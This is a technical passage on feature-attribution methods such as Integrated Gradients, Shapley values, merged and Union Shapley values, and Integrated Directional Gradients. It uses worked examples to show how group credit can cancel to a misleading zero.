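*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) handles this case with a rule called RevealCancel. The rule is part of DeepLIFT, which traces differences from the baseline backwards through a network, one unit at a time. At each unit, RevealCancel separates the positive changes in the unit's input from the negative ones. It then calculates each part's effect with and without the other part already present, and credits the part with the average of the two.

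We can write $\min(x_1,x_2)$ as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The change in $x_1$ contributes +1 to the change in the ReLU's input, and the change in $x_2$ contributes −3.

- Alone, the positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 1. Once the negative part is present, it has no effect. Its average is 1/2.
- Alone, the negative part has no effect. Once the positive part is present, it lowers the ReLU's output from 1 to 0. Its average is −1/2.

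The model subtracts the ReLU, so $x_1$ gets $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$ and $x_2$ gets $0 + 1/2 = 1/2$, the same as their baseline Shapley values.

RevealCancel can give misleading credits when a small net change in a unit's input is only noise. Suppose a unit outputs 0 unless its input rises by more than 1, in which case it outputs the excess. If the input receives changes of +3 and −2.5, the net change is 0.5 and the output stays at 0, but RevealCancel gives the two parts credits of 1 and −1. When such a small net change is noise, the DeepLIFT paper prefers its simpler Rescale rule, which gives both parts zero.

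*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) lists RevealCancel with Deep Taylor and LRP-$\alpha\beta$ as methods that treat positive and negative contributions separately because letting them cancel can be misleading.

### A zero that hides the group's effect

Consider

$$f = x_3(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_1x_2).$$

At the input, the output is $2 + 2 - 3 = 1$. Returning $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0 lowers the output to 0, so the removal effect of the pair is the entire output change. Yet both methods assign zero to both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

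For Integrated Gradients, the partial derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_3(2 - 3x_2)$. On the straight line all three features equal $\alpha$, which gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = \int_0^1 \alpha(2 - 3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

The model treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ alike, so $x_2$ also gets 0. Feature 3 gets

$$\mathrm{IG}_3 = \int_0^1 (4\alpha - 3\alpha^2)\,d\alpha = 2 - 1 = 1.$$

For the baseline Shapley value, the credit for switching $x_1$ depends on which features are already at their input values:

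| Already switched | Number of orders | Output before | Output after | Credit to $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Over the six orders, feature 1's credits add up to $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$. Feature 2 also gets 0, by the same calculation, and feature 3 gets the whole output change of 1.

The zeros arise because $x_1$ pushes the output up while $x_2$ is low and down once $x_2$ is high. In the earlier example $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$, the reader could tell from the members' scores of 1 and −1 that something was cancelling. Here the cancellation happens within each member's score, so the reader can't see it from the scores. Adding up absolute values doesn't help either, since $|0| + |0| = 0$.

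The insertion effect doesn't reveal the problem either, because $x_3 = 0$ switches off the rest of the model. Of the tests so far, only removing the pair shows its effect.

A path method can reveal this cancellation if the software records positive and negative credit separately along the path. The slope $\alpha(2-3\alpha)$ is positive up to $\alpha = 2/3$ and negative afterwards, so feature 1 receives a credit of $4/27 \approx 0.15$ on the first part of the path and $-4/27$ on the second.

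A simpler remedy is to move the baseline to $(0,0,1)$. The baseline and the input then differ only in the pair, so the null-attribution axiom applies. Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of $\int_0^1(2-3\alpha)\,d\alpha = 1/2$ and $x_2$ the same score. The pair's total score is therefore 1, which equals the effect of removing it.

The score is exactly zero only for particular coefficients. If we replace the 3 in the model with 2.9, each member gets about 0.03, and the pair's score is only 0.07 even though its removal effect is 1.1. An analyst who ignores small scores would therefore make the same mistake.

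Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, warn generally about such zeros, because signed effects can cancel along the path of Integrated Gradients or across the feature combinations in a Shapley value. How often this happens in practice is unclear. When discussing a causal version of the Shapley value, they stress that they are not claiming that cancellation is common, and they know of no work that establishes how often it occurs.

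### An objection to removing features

Some researchers distrust experiments that remove features. Sikdar and colleagues argue that replacing a word with a blank gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data, which makes its output questionable. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the same concern about altered images, whose scores might drop only because the network wasn't trained on anything like them.

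This is a good reason to be careful with grey patches and blank words. It is less of a problem if the altered input is itself realistic, such as a loan application with a clean payment record. Gradient methods have the same problem. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline evaluates the model on scaled-down word embeddings, which don't correspond to any real text. Sikdar and colleagues list evaluation on in-distribution inputs as an advantage of their own method, but it uses the same straight-line path from baseline to input.

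### Integrated Directional Gradients

Their method, Integrated Directional Gradients, is meant to give phrases a score that can't cancel. It starts from a family $M$ of groups that the analyst considers meaningful. For text, the groups come from a parse tree, which splits a sentence into phrases and the phrases into words. The family also contains each feature on its own and the set of all features.

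The first step measures how the output responds when a group moves. Let $z^S$ be the vector $x - x'$ with every entry outside $S$ replaced by zero. Dividing it by its length gives a direction, and the directional gradient is the slope of $f$ in that direction. The method averages this slope over the straight line from baseline to input:

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot\frac{z^S}{\lVert z^S\rVert}\,d\alpha.$$

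Writing out the dot product shows how this relates to Integrated Gradients:

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \frac{1}{\lVert z^S\rVert}\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{IG}_i.$$

It is the group's ordinary signed score divided by the distance the group travels. So far, members can still cancel.

The second step takes the absolute value and divides it by the total for all meaningful groups. The result is the group's dividend:

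$$d(S) = \frac{|\mathrm{IDG}(S)|}{\sum_{T\in M}|\mathrm{IDG}(T)|}.$$

Groups outside $M$ have a dividend of zero. The last step adds up the dividends of all meaningful groups contained in $S$, including $S$ itself if it is meaningful, to get the group's value $v(S)$. The value of the whole input is always 1, so $v(S)$ is a share of importance and doesn't show how far the output moved.

For $f = x_1x_2$, each feature has an Integrated Gradients score of 1/2 and travels a distance of 1, so its directional score is 1/2. The pair has a total score of 1 and travels $\sqrt2$, so its directional score is $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$. The three directional scores add up to 1.71, so the value of $x_1$ is $0.5/1.71 \approx 0.29$ and the value of the pair is 1.

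The table below compares the methods on the four models so far. For the models with three features, the meaningful groups are the single features, the pair $\{1,2\}$ and the whole set.

| Model | Group | Insertion effect | Removal effect | Integrated Gradients and Shapley | Integrated Directional Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2 + x_3$ | $\{1,2\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| $x_1x_2$ | $\{1\}$ | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.29 |
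| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | $\{1\}$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.29 |
| $x_3(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_1x_2)$ | $\{1,2\}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The new method replaces the harmless zero in the first row with a large value and keeps the misleading zero in the last. Taking absolute values prevents different members from cancelling each other, but the method does this only after integrating along the path, when each member's own effects have already cancelled. The 0.56 in the first row is reasonable as a sign that the pair contains influential features, but it would be wrong to read it as the effect of the pair as a whole.

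Sikdar and colleagues describe a group's dividend as the importance of the interaction among its members, but the dividend isn't zero when there is no interaction. For $f = x_1 + x_2$, the pair's directional score is $2/\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, larger than the score of 1 for either feature.

In their own example, the phrase dividends are tiny. For the review "Frenetic but not really funny", the words "not", "really" and "funny" have values of 0.165, 0.099 and 0.189, which add up to 0.453. The phrase "not really funny" has a value of 0.454, so only about 0.001 is left to represent the effect of the negation. This is probably because each word contributes hundreds of single-feature dividends, while a phrase adds only one of its own.

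### When this method satisfies the axiom

If only the group differs between input and baseline, Integrated Directional Gradients satisfies the null-attribution axiom. Suppose $x$ and $x'$ differ only on $S$ and their outputs differ. By the earlier proof for path methods, the Integrated Gradients scores in $S$ add up to the output change, so at least one member $i$ has a non-zero score. Feature $i$ must have changed, since an unchanged feature scores zero, and dividing its score by the size of its change leaves a non-zero result. Every group containing a single feature belongs to $M$, so $d(\{i\}) > 0$. The value $v(S)$ includes $d(\{i\})$ and has no negative terms, so $v(S) > 0$.

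The proof relies on single features being meaningful. It would also be enough for $S$ itself to belong to $M$, because its directional score is then the output change divided by a distance. If $M$ contained neither $S$ nor the single features, $S$ could get zero credit. For example, $v(\{1\}) = 0$ when $f = x_1$ and $M$ contains only the set of all features.

The formula is undefined for an unchanged group because $z^S$ is then the zero vector, which has no direction. This happens in the proof above for each individual feature outside $S$. Setting the directional score of an unchanged group to zero fixes the problem.

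### A gap in the broader axiom

Sikdar and colleagues claim more than this. If changing a feature alone always changes the output, their Axiom 5, which they also call Sensitivity (a), requires a positive value for that feature and for every group that contains it. The axiom doesn't require the other features to stay the same.

The proof assumes that the input and baseline differ only in the feature in question, and shows that the feature's directional score is then the output change divided by the distance. This is correct, but it omits the usual case, in which other features change too. The proof is complete if the axiom is meant only for pairs that differ in one feature, but the axiom as written is false. The counterexample below comes from a new check of the axiom against its proof, not from a published erratum.

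Let

$$f = (x_1 - x_2)^3 + x_2,$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. For any fixed $x_2$, the output rises whenever $x_1$ rises, because a cube always increases. Feature 1 therefore always matters in the sense of Axiom 5.

The partial derivatives are $3(x_1-x_2)^2$ and $1 - 3(x_1-x_2)^2$. Along the straight line, $x_1$ equals $x_2$, so the derivatives are 0 and 1 at every point. Integrated Gradients therefore gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The directional score of $x_1$ and its value $v(\{1\})$ are also 0, but Axiom 5 requires $v(\{1\})$ to be positive.

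The baseline Shapley value gives the opposite result. The outputs at the four corners are

$$f(0,0)=0,\quad f(1,0)=1,\quad f(0,1)=0,\quad f(1,1)=1.$$

Switching $x_1$ raises the output by 1 whether it is switched first or second, and switching $x_2$ never changes the output, so feature 1 gets 1 and feature 2 gets 0. The two methods can disagree because a cube isn't multilinear. Neither result breaks the null-attribution axiom, since both features change and the pair gets 1 under both methods.

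The missing assumption is that the partial derivative is non-zero on some stretch of the path. For a smooth model, this is enough. If changing $x_1$ alone always changes the output, then raising it must either always increase the output or always decrease it, whatever the values of the other features, because the effect would have to pass through zero to switch direction. The derivative therefore never changes sign, so positive and negative contributions cannot cancel, and the integral is zero only if the derivative is zero at almost every point of the path.

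By the same reasoning, the baseline Shapley value always gives such a feature a non-zero score when the feature's value differs between baseline and input. Switching the feature from its baseline value to its input value always moves the output in the same direction, so the average change can't be zero. If an analyst knows that an output always rises with a feature, as a bank might require of its risk model, this property counts in favour of the Shapley value.

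Adding the missing assumption makes the axiom hold, but readers may still find the scores unsatisfactory. If the baseline is moved slightly to $(0, 0.1)$, the derivative is positive everywhere on the path before the endpoint. Integrated Gradients now gives $x_1$ a score of 0.01 out of an output change of 0.901, while the baseline Shapley value of $x_1$ is 0.865. The axiom forbids only scores of exactly zero, so it allows a score this far below the Shapley value.

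Axiom 6, the method's version of the dummy axiom, has a similar gap. It requires a group's value to stay the same when we add a feature the model doesn't depend on. For $f = x_1$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the directional scores are 1 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 0.71 for the pair. The value of $\{1\}$ is 0.59, but adding the irrelevant $x_2$ raises it to 1. The proof compares directional scores, but the axiom is about values, which also include the dividends of smaller groups.

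### Why one score per feature can't match every removal

A natural way to rule out misleading zeros is to require Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$, so that every group's summed score equals its removal effect. The product $x_1x_2$ has already shown that this can be impossible. With two features, it is possible only if the separate removal effects add up to the joint one:

$$\big[f(x_1,x_2) - f(x'_1,x_2)\big] + \big[f(x_1,x_2) - f(x_1,x'_2)\big] = f(x_1,x_2) - f(x'_1,x'_2).$$

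Rearranging gives a condition on the model alone:

$$f(x_1,x_2) - f(x'_1,x_2) - f(x_1,x'_2) + f(x'_1,x'_2) = 0.$$

If the left side isn't zero, no choice of scores can work. The left side equals 1 for AND and −1 for OR. Tsang and colleagues use this expression to detect interactions, and they explain that it is zero exactly when a plane passes through the model's outputs at the four corners.

With more features, the model must be additive on all the mixed inputs, in which each feature has either its baseline or its input value. This means that returning a group to its baseline values must lower the output by the sum of fixed amounts, one for each member. Three features have three scores but seven non-empty groups, so the scores can meet all seven conditions only if the model is additive in this way.

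The model doesn't have to be additive anywhere else. The cubic example satisfies the condition, since $1 - 0 - 1 + 0 = 0$. It has the same values as $f = x_1$ at its four corners. The Shapley scores of 1 and 0 therefore match every removal effect, while the Integrated Gradients scores of 0 and 1 match only the effect of removing both features.

Ancona and colleagues introduced Sensitivity-$n$, which becomes completeness when $n$ is the total number of features. They state that five methods, including Integrated Gradients and occlusion, satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ if and only if the model is linear. Occlusion scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature alone is removed.

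One step in their proof is too strong: that any nonlinear model must have two features whose separate removal effects don't add up to their joint effect. The model $x_1^2 + x_2$ is a counterexample. Between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, each feature has a removal effect of 1 and the pair has an effect of 2. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients both give scores of 1 and 1, which match the effects of each feature and of the pair. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 2 and 1, which don't. Occlusion scores match the removal effects of every group exactly when the model is additive on the mixed inputs.

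Checking pairs can also miss an interaction. Suppose the output is 1 if at least one of three features is 1. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, so occlusion scores all three zero, and these scores match every single and joint effect up to $n = 2$. But removing all three lowers the output to 0.

Ancona and colleagues saw something similar in a handwritten zero. When they removed pixels in order of their occlusion scores, the output at first changed faster than when they used the Integrated Gradients ranking, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that one white pixel in the empty middle of the digit would hardly matter, while several together would.

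They also measured how closely scores track removal effects. For each group size $n$ up to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random groups from an input, computed the correlation between the groups' summed scores and the effects of removing them, and averaged the result over 1,000 inputs. Occlusion did best for very small groups but got steadily worse as groups grew, and Integrated Gradients was better for larger ones. On a shallow network for film reviews, all the methods did almost equally well because the network was nearly linear.

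Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes this test. By default, it uses groups of up to 80% of the features and replaces them with black. A high correlation is useful evidence about a method in general, but a particular phrase or region can still wrongly receive zero credit. A random half of an image's pixels includes all ten pixels of a given group only about once in a thousand draws. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every score would leave the result unchanged.

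*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes a weaker requirement, group-based faithfulness, under which two groups with the same summed score must have the same effect on the output. The scores of 1/2 and 1/2 for AND and OR meet this requirement when the effect is measured by removing features. The scores for $x_3(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 3x_1x_2)$ do not, because the groups $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ both get 0, yet removing the first raises the output by 1 and removing the second lowers it by 1. The requirement therefore rules out the misleading zero and can still be satisfied. However, it is easy to satisfy, because any scores whose group sums are all different meet it automatically, however poor they are.

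*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large the mismatch must be by adding up the errors over all groups and finding the scores with the smallest total. For AND, the smallest possible total is 1 for both insertion and removal, and scores of 1/2 and 1/2 achieve it in both cases. Scores of 0 and 0 also achieve it for insertion, so an evaluation based only on insertion would accept two false zeros, even though their total error for removal is 3.

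For larger products and sums of products, You and colleagues find that the smallest total error grows exponentially with the number of features. Much of that growth comes from the number of groups, which doubles with each added feature. For a product of ten features, giving each a score of 0.2 produces a total removal error of 251, an average of 0.25 across 1,023 groups. For a product of two features, the smallest average is 0.33. The growing total therefore reflects a widespread mismatch rather than a larger error in the typical group.

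The mismatch disappears if groups can have their own scores. You et al. prove that for a polynomial with $m$ terms, at most $m$ well-chosen groups are needed to bring both kinds of error to zero. For the product $x_1x_2$, a single score of 1 for the pair is enough. Inserting only one feature adds nothing because the pair is incomplete, and removing either feature from the complete pair subtracts the full 1.

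## Scoring the group as one unit

A group can be scored as one unit instead of by adding up its members' scores. ArchAttribute, for example, switches all the group's members at once while every other feature stays at its baseline value. The merged Shapley value also switches the group as a whole, but averages the effect over the possible states of the other features.

To compute it, treat the group $S$ as a single player and each feature outside it as a separate player. The players switch from baseline to input values one at a time, and the group's score is its average effect over all orders:

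$$\mathrm{MS}(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\big[v(T\cup S)-v(T)\big].$$

As before, $v(T)$ is the model's output when only the features in $T$ have their input values. Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto proposed this score in 2007, and other researchers have since proposed it under different names. In *The Shapley Group Value* (2018), Flores, Molina and Tejada use it to choose groups, such as the members of a terrorist network for the police to target. They point out that the best individuals don't generally form the best group.

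Merging gives the pair $\{1,2\}$ a nonzero score in $f = x_3(2x_1+2x_2-3x_1x_2)$, where its members each scored zero between $(0,0,0)$ and $(1,1,1)$. The pair and $x_3$ can switch in only two orders. Switching the pair first leaves the output at 0, while switching it second raises the output from 0 to 1. The merged score is the average of these two changes, 1/2, and $x_3$ gets the other 1/2.

The sum of the members' Shapley values also includes the two orders in which $x_3$ switches between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In those orders, the first member gets 0, $x_3$ gets 2 and the second member gets −1. The pair's credit of −1 in each cancels its credit of 1 in each of the two orders that start with $x_3$. Merging keeps only the orders in which the members switch consecutively.

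The Owen value uses the same restricted orders to divide the merged score among the members. Here it gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ 1/4 each.

With only one player outside the group, the merged Shapley value is the average of the group's insertion and removal effects. Here those effects are 0 and 1, so the score is 1/2, which matches neither. Giving each group its own score avoids the restriction behind the error bounds of You and colleagues, but the merged Shapley value is still a compromise between the two effects.

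### Where adding and merging differ

When the input to a multilinear model changes from all zeros to all ones, each term adds its coefficient to the output change. Suppose a term contains $t$ features, $q$ of them in the group. Summing the Shapley values gives the group a share $q/t$ of the coefficient. The merged score gives it $1/(t-q+1)$, because the group now counts as one player.

These shares are equal if the term contains exactly one member of the group or no outsiders. Adding and merging can therefore differ only if a term combines at least two members with at least one outsider. In the example, that term is $-3x_1x_2x_3$. Adding gives the pair two-thirds of it, or −2, and merging gives the pair half, or −1.5. The other two terms give the pair a combined 2 under both rules, so the pair's total is 0 with adding and 1/2 with merging.

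The same comparison works for other models because the baseline Shapley value uses only a model's outputs at mixed inputs, and some multilinear function always matches those outputs.

Merging makes no difference to Integrated Gradients. Replace the group with one variable $z$ that moves all its members together from baseline to input as it goes from 0 to 1:

$$g(z,x_{-S}) = f\big(x'_S+z(x_S-x'_S),\,x_{-S}\big).$$

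By the chain rule, the slope of $g$ with respect to $z$ is $\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. On the straight line $z=\alpha$, integrating this slope gives

$$\int_0^1\sum_{i\in S}(x_i-x'_i)\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha=\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{IG}_i.$$

The members already change together along this path, so merging them doesn't remove the zero. In the example, $g=x_3(4z-3z^2)$, and the merged feature scores $\int_0^1\alpha(4-6\alpha)\,d\alpha=0$. An analyst who wants to avoid this zero has to change the method or the baseline.

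A summed Shapley score can also depend on how a bank records the same facts. Chen and colleagues consider a credit file in which column $x_1$ counts overdue payments less than three months late and column $x_2$ counts those more than three months late. Their model is $\sigma(-10+x_1+2x_2+x_3)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The baseline is all zeros and the input is $(0,40,20)$, so the output rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone is enough to cause the rise, so each gets about 1/2, and the two overdue columns together get about 1/2.

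The bank could instead record the total number of overdue payments and the number more than three months late. Both columns would then contain 40, and the equivalent model would be $\sigma(-10+\text{total}+\text{long}+x_3)$. Any one of the three features can now bring the output close to 1, so each gets about 1/3 of the credit. The two overdue columns together get 2/3, more than before, although the applicant's record is the same. One of the mixed inputs used to compute this credit is impossible, because it has 40 long-overdue payments but a total of zero.

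The merged Shapley value gives the overdue columns 1/2 in both versions. Chen and colleagues prove that no invertible re-encoding within a group can change the group's merged score. Integrated Gradients also gives the group the same total, about 0.8, in both versions, but its guarantee covers only re-encodings that scale, shift and add columns.

### Exact credit for the merged group

The merged Shapley value satisfies the null-attribution axiom. Suppose the input and baseline differ only on $S$. Switching a feature outside $S$ replaces its value with the same value, so for every set $T$ of outsiders,

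$$v(T\cup S)=f(x),\qquad v(T)=f(x').$$

Every bracket in the formula for the merged score then equals $f(x)-f(x')$. The weights add up to 1, so $\mathrm{MS}(S)=f(x)-f(x')$. Every outsider is a null player, so it gets zero. The members' Shapley values add up to the same total, by the earlier proof from completeness and the unchanged-feature rule.

The argument works for any weights that add up to 1. Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto define a family of scores with such weights, the generalized semivalues, and all of them give exact credit in this case.

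### Null axioms for coalitions

Game theorists have extended the dummy axiom to groups in different ways. Kępczyński and Skibski (2026) compare several of the resulting scores in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*.

Marichal, Kojadinovic and Fujimoto call a group a dummy coalition if adding it to any set of outsiders changes the output by the same amount. Their axiom requires the group's score to equal that amount. If the amount is zero, the score must be zero, even if the group's members affect the output individually.

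For $f=x_3(1+x_1-x_1x_2)$, switching $x_1$ and $x_2$ together does not change the output at any value of $x_3$, so the axiom requires the pair to get zero credit. The merged score is 0, but the members' Shapley values are 1/6 and −1/3, so their sum, −1/6, violates the axiom. This non-zero credit comes from mixed inputs in which only one member has switched.

A group that matters only through its interaction with outsiders is not a dummy coalition, because its effect depends on which outsiders have switched. The axiom therefore doesn't require a zero, but it doesn't rule one out either. If there is only one outsider, the merged score can't be zero: inserting the group alone has no effect, and adding it after the outsider must have one. With two outsiders, the effects can cancel. In

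$$f=x_1x_2(x_3+x_4-3x_3x_4),$$

adding the pair $\{1,2\}$ has no effect at the baseline, raises the output by 1 if either outsider has switched, and lowers it by 1 if both have. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so the merged score is $0+1/6+1/6-1/3=0$. Yet removing the pair from the input raises the output from −1 to 0. Merging thus cures the false zero in the earlier example but not false zeros in general. The members' summed Shapley score here is −1/6.

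Flores and colleagues use a different condition, the group-null property, which concerns single players: adding a null player to a group must leave the group's score unchanged. A group made up entirely of null players therefore gets zero. If a group affects the output through players outside it, at least one of its members isn't null, so the property doesn't determine its score. Both the merged score and the sum satisfy the property, even though the sum gives a misleading zero for $x_3(2x_1+2x_2-3x_1x_2)$.

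Flores and colleagues' characterisation distinguishes the two scores by their values for the product of all $n$ features. It requires a group of $c$ features to score $1/(n-c+1)$. If they replace this with $c/n$ and keep their other axioms, they get the sum. For a product of ten features, a group of nine scores 1/2 under merging and 9/10 under the sum.

Flores and colleagues defend the lower figure by comparing it to a vote that needs unanimity, where a large party has no more power than a small one. That comparison is reasonable for bargaining, but it doesn't fit a model, whose features don't negotiate with each other. A better reason to merge features is that they record a single fact and would change together.

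*Joint Shapley Values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) proposes a joint null axiom, under which a group gets zero credit if adding it to a set of outside features never changes the output. This covers dummy coalitions whose constant effect is zero. The axiom doesn't apply to a group that changes the output only in combination with outside features, but such a group can still get zero if its positive and negative effects cancel.

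The joint Shapley value distributes the output change over all groups up to a chosen size $k$, including groups that overlap. The score of a group $S$ is a weighted sum of $v(T\cup S)-v(T)$ over sets $T$ of features outside $S$, with non-negative weights that depend on the size of $T$. With three features and $k=3$, the weights for zero, one and two outside features are 1/7, 1/21 and 5/21. In $x_3(2x_1+2x_2-3x_1x_2)$, the pair $\{x_1,x_2\}$ therefore gets only 1/21, because adding it changes the output only when $x_3$ is present.

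If only that pair differs between input and baseline, its joint Shapley value is $1/7+1/21=4/21$ of the output change. This value is nonzero, so it satisfies the null-attribution axiom, but it is not exact credit because overlapping groups such as $\{1\}$ and $\{1,2,3\}$ get much of the rest. With four features and $k=4$, the pair $\{1,2\}$ has a joint Shapley value of zero in the model $x_1x_2(3x_3+3x_4-8x_3x_4)$, although removing the pair raises the output by 2.

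### Removing members one at a time

Kępczyński and Skibski propose another score, the Union Shapley value. It is the sum of one member's Shapley value, the next member's Shapley value after the first is removed from the game, and so on through the group. They prove that the total doesn't depend on the order of removal. For a multilinear model whose features change from zeros to ones, the group gets $1/t$ of the coefficient of every term that contains one or more of its members, where $t$ is the number of features in the term.

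The motivating example for the Union Shapley value is equivalent to $f=x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. The pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ both score 1, whether we add the individual Shapley values or merge each pair into one feature. But removing $\{1,2\}$ eliminates one product, while removing $\{1,3\}$ eliminates both. The Union Shapley values reflect this difference, with 1/2 for $\{1,2\}$ and 1 for $\{1,3\}$. This makes the score useful for choosing a fixed number of features whose loss would damage the model most, though in this example the same difference shows up in how much the output drops when each pair is removed, which is 1 for $\{1,2\}$ and 2 for $\{1,3\}$.

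The Union Shapley value violates the null-attribution axiom, which is a serious flaw in a score for credit. Let $f=x_1+x_2-4x_1x_2$. When both features go from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −2. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is $1-2=-1$. After $x_1$ is removed, $x_2$ has a Shapley value of 1. The pair's score is the sum of these values, $-1+1=0$, even though the pair contains every feature that changed.

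A similar cancellation can give a score of zero to a group that affects the output only in combination with a feature outside it. For $x_3(x_1+x_2-3x_1x_2)$, the pair $\{1,2\}$ gets $1/2+1/2-1=0$, but removing it raises the output from −1 to 0. Such cancellations can't happen if all the coefficients are non-negative. Kępczyński and Skibski require a group's score to be non-negative only for games with non-negative coefficients, arguing that groups whose members work badly together may deserve a negative score.

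### Credit and interaction

An interaction index measures how much a group's effect differs from the sum of its members' effects. For a pair, the Interaction Index averages the earlier two-feature measure of interaction over the states of the features outside the pair. That measure gave 0 for $f=x_1+x_2$, although the output rises by 2 when both features change.

The index can also be nonzero when changing the whole group leaves the output unchanged. The function $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$ is an exclusive OR, which equals 1 only if exactly one feature is 1. Switching both features from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 0, but the index is −2. Harris and colleagues argue that a measure of joint importance should give such a pair zero, as theirs does. Both scores are right because the index measures the strong interaction between the features, while the measure of joint importance reflects their combined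 effect, which is zero.

Kępczyński and Skibski use axioms to distinguish measures of credit from measures of interaction. When a feature with a constant effect joins a group, a measure of credit should add that effect to the group's score. A measure of interaction should give zero to any group of two or more features that contains such a feature. An interaction index isn't meant to satisfy the null-attribution axiom, and the zero requirement makes that impossible.

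They also define an Intersection Shapley value, which shares out only the terms that contain the whole group. For any pair, the Union and Intersection values add up to the sum of the two Shapley values. In $x_3(2x_1+2x_2-3x_1x_2)$, the Union value is 1 and the Intersection value is −1, so the pair's positive joint value and negative interaction cancel, giving a summed score of zero.

The table compares the scores of the pair $\{1,2\}$ between all zeros and all ones. The joint Shapley values allow groups of every size.

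| Measure | $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1+x_2-4x_1x_2$ | $x_3(2x_1+2x_2-3x_1x_2)$ | $x_3(1+x_1-x_1x_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output change | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Removal effect of the pair | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum of Shapley values | 2 | −2 | 0 | −1/6 |
| Merged Shapley value | 2 | −2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Joint Shapley value | 2/3 | −2/3 | 1/21 | 0 |
| Union Shapley value | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Interaction Index | 0 | −4 | −3/2 | −1/2 |

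Adding feature scores is convenient when an analyst wants to try many groupings, because the same scores work for every grouping and the group totals always add up to the output change. Merging features into one player suits a group that represents one fact, but each new grouping needs a new calculation. With merging, a score also depends on how the other features are grouped. In $x_1x_2x_3$, for example, feature 1 gets 1/3 if the other two are separate players and 1/2 if they form a group.

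The joint Shapley value scores groups of different sizes on one scale, but its scores are harder to interpret because a group that caused the whole change may get only a small fraction of the credit. An analyst needs an interaction index to learn whether "not funny" means something different from its separate words.

### Correlated columns and stable scores

In practice, merging is mainly useful for tables with many related columns. *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, by Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, divides the columns into groups and computes a Shapley value for each group. Dividing 50 columns into five groups cuts the number of terms in each score by a factor of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion.

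One example explains a model that predicts car insurance claims from 23 columns, grouped into personal information, track record and details of the car. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, the personal information lowered the predicted risk, while the track record and, to some extent, the car raised it. Another example reduces 22,283 gene measurements to 50 known gene sets before fitting a model of bowel disease. Most scores for individual gene measurements would probably have been close to zero.

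These examples fill in missing columns with values that are likely given the known ones, rather than with a fixed baseline, so the proof of exact credit above doesn't apply. A group is guaranteed zero credit only if it contributes neither directly nor through other features.

In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) compare this conditional method with a marginal one, which draws the missing values from the data without regard to the known ones. They show that marginal scores can be unstable when columns are correlated, meaning that two models with almost the same predictions on real data may get very different scores.

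In one of their examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical, every column has a mean of zero, and the model is

$$f_\alpha=(1+\alpha)x_1+(1-\alpha)x_2+x_3.$$

Changing $\alpha$ hardly affects the predictions, since it only moves weight between two near-copies. But the marginal scores of the copies are $(1+\alpha)x_1$ and $(1-\alpha)x_2$. If both columns equal 1, the scores are 1 and 1 when $\alpha=0$, and 2 and 0 when $\alpha=1$. A bank that retrained its model could see a column's score fall to zero with almost no change in its decisions. The pair's total is 2 in both cases.

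Adding the scores is enough here because the model has no interactions. Suppose instead that $f=x_2x_3$, that $x_1$ is an exact copy of $x_2$, and that $x_3$ is independent of both. All the means are again zero, and all three columns equal 1 in the input. The summed score of $\{1,2\}$ is 1/2 with the marginal method but 1/3 with the conditional one. The merged score is 1/2 with both methods.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree when the groups are statistically independent. Knowing one group's values then reveals nothing about the others, so both methods fill in missing groups in the same way. Independence also guarantees that models with nearly the same predictions on the data get nearly the same group scores. Without it, the marginal scores lose this guarantee.

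Miroshnikov and colleagues find suitable groups by clustering columns with the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships. In their simulated data, two columns traced a noisy circle. Clustering by ordinary correlation separated them, while clustering by the maximal information coefficient kept them together.

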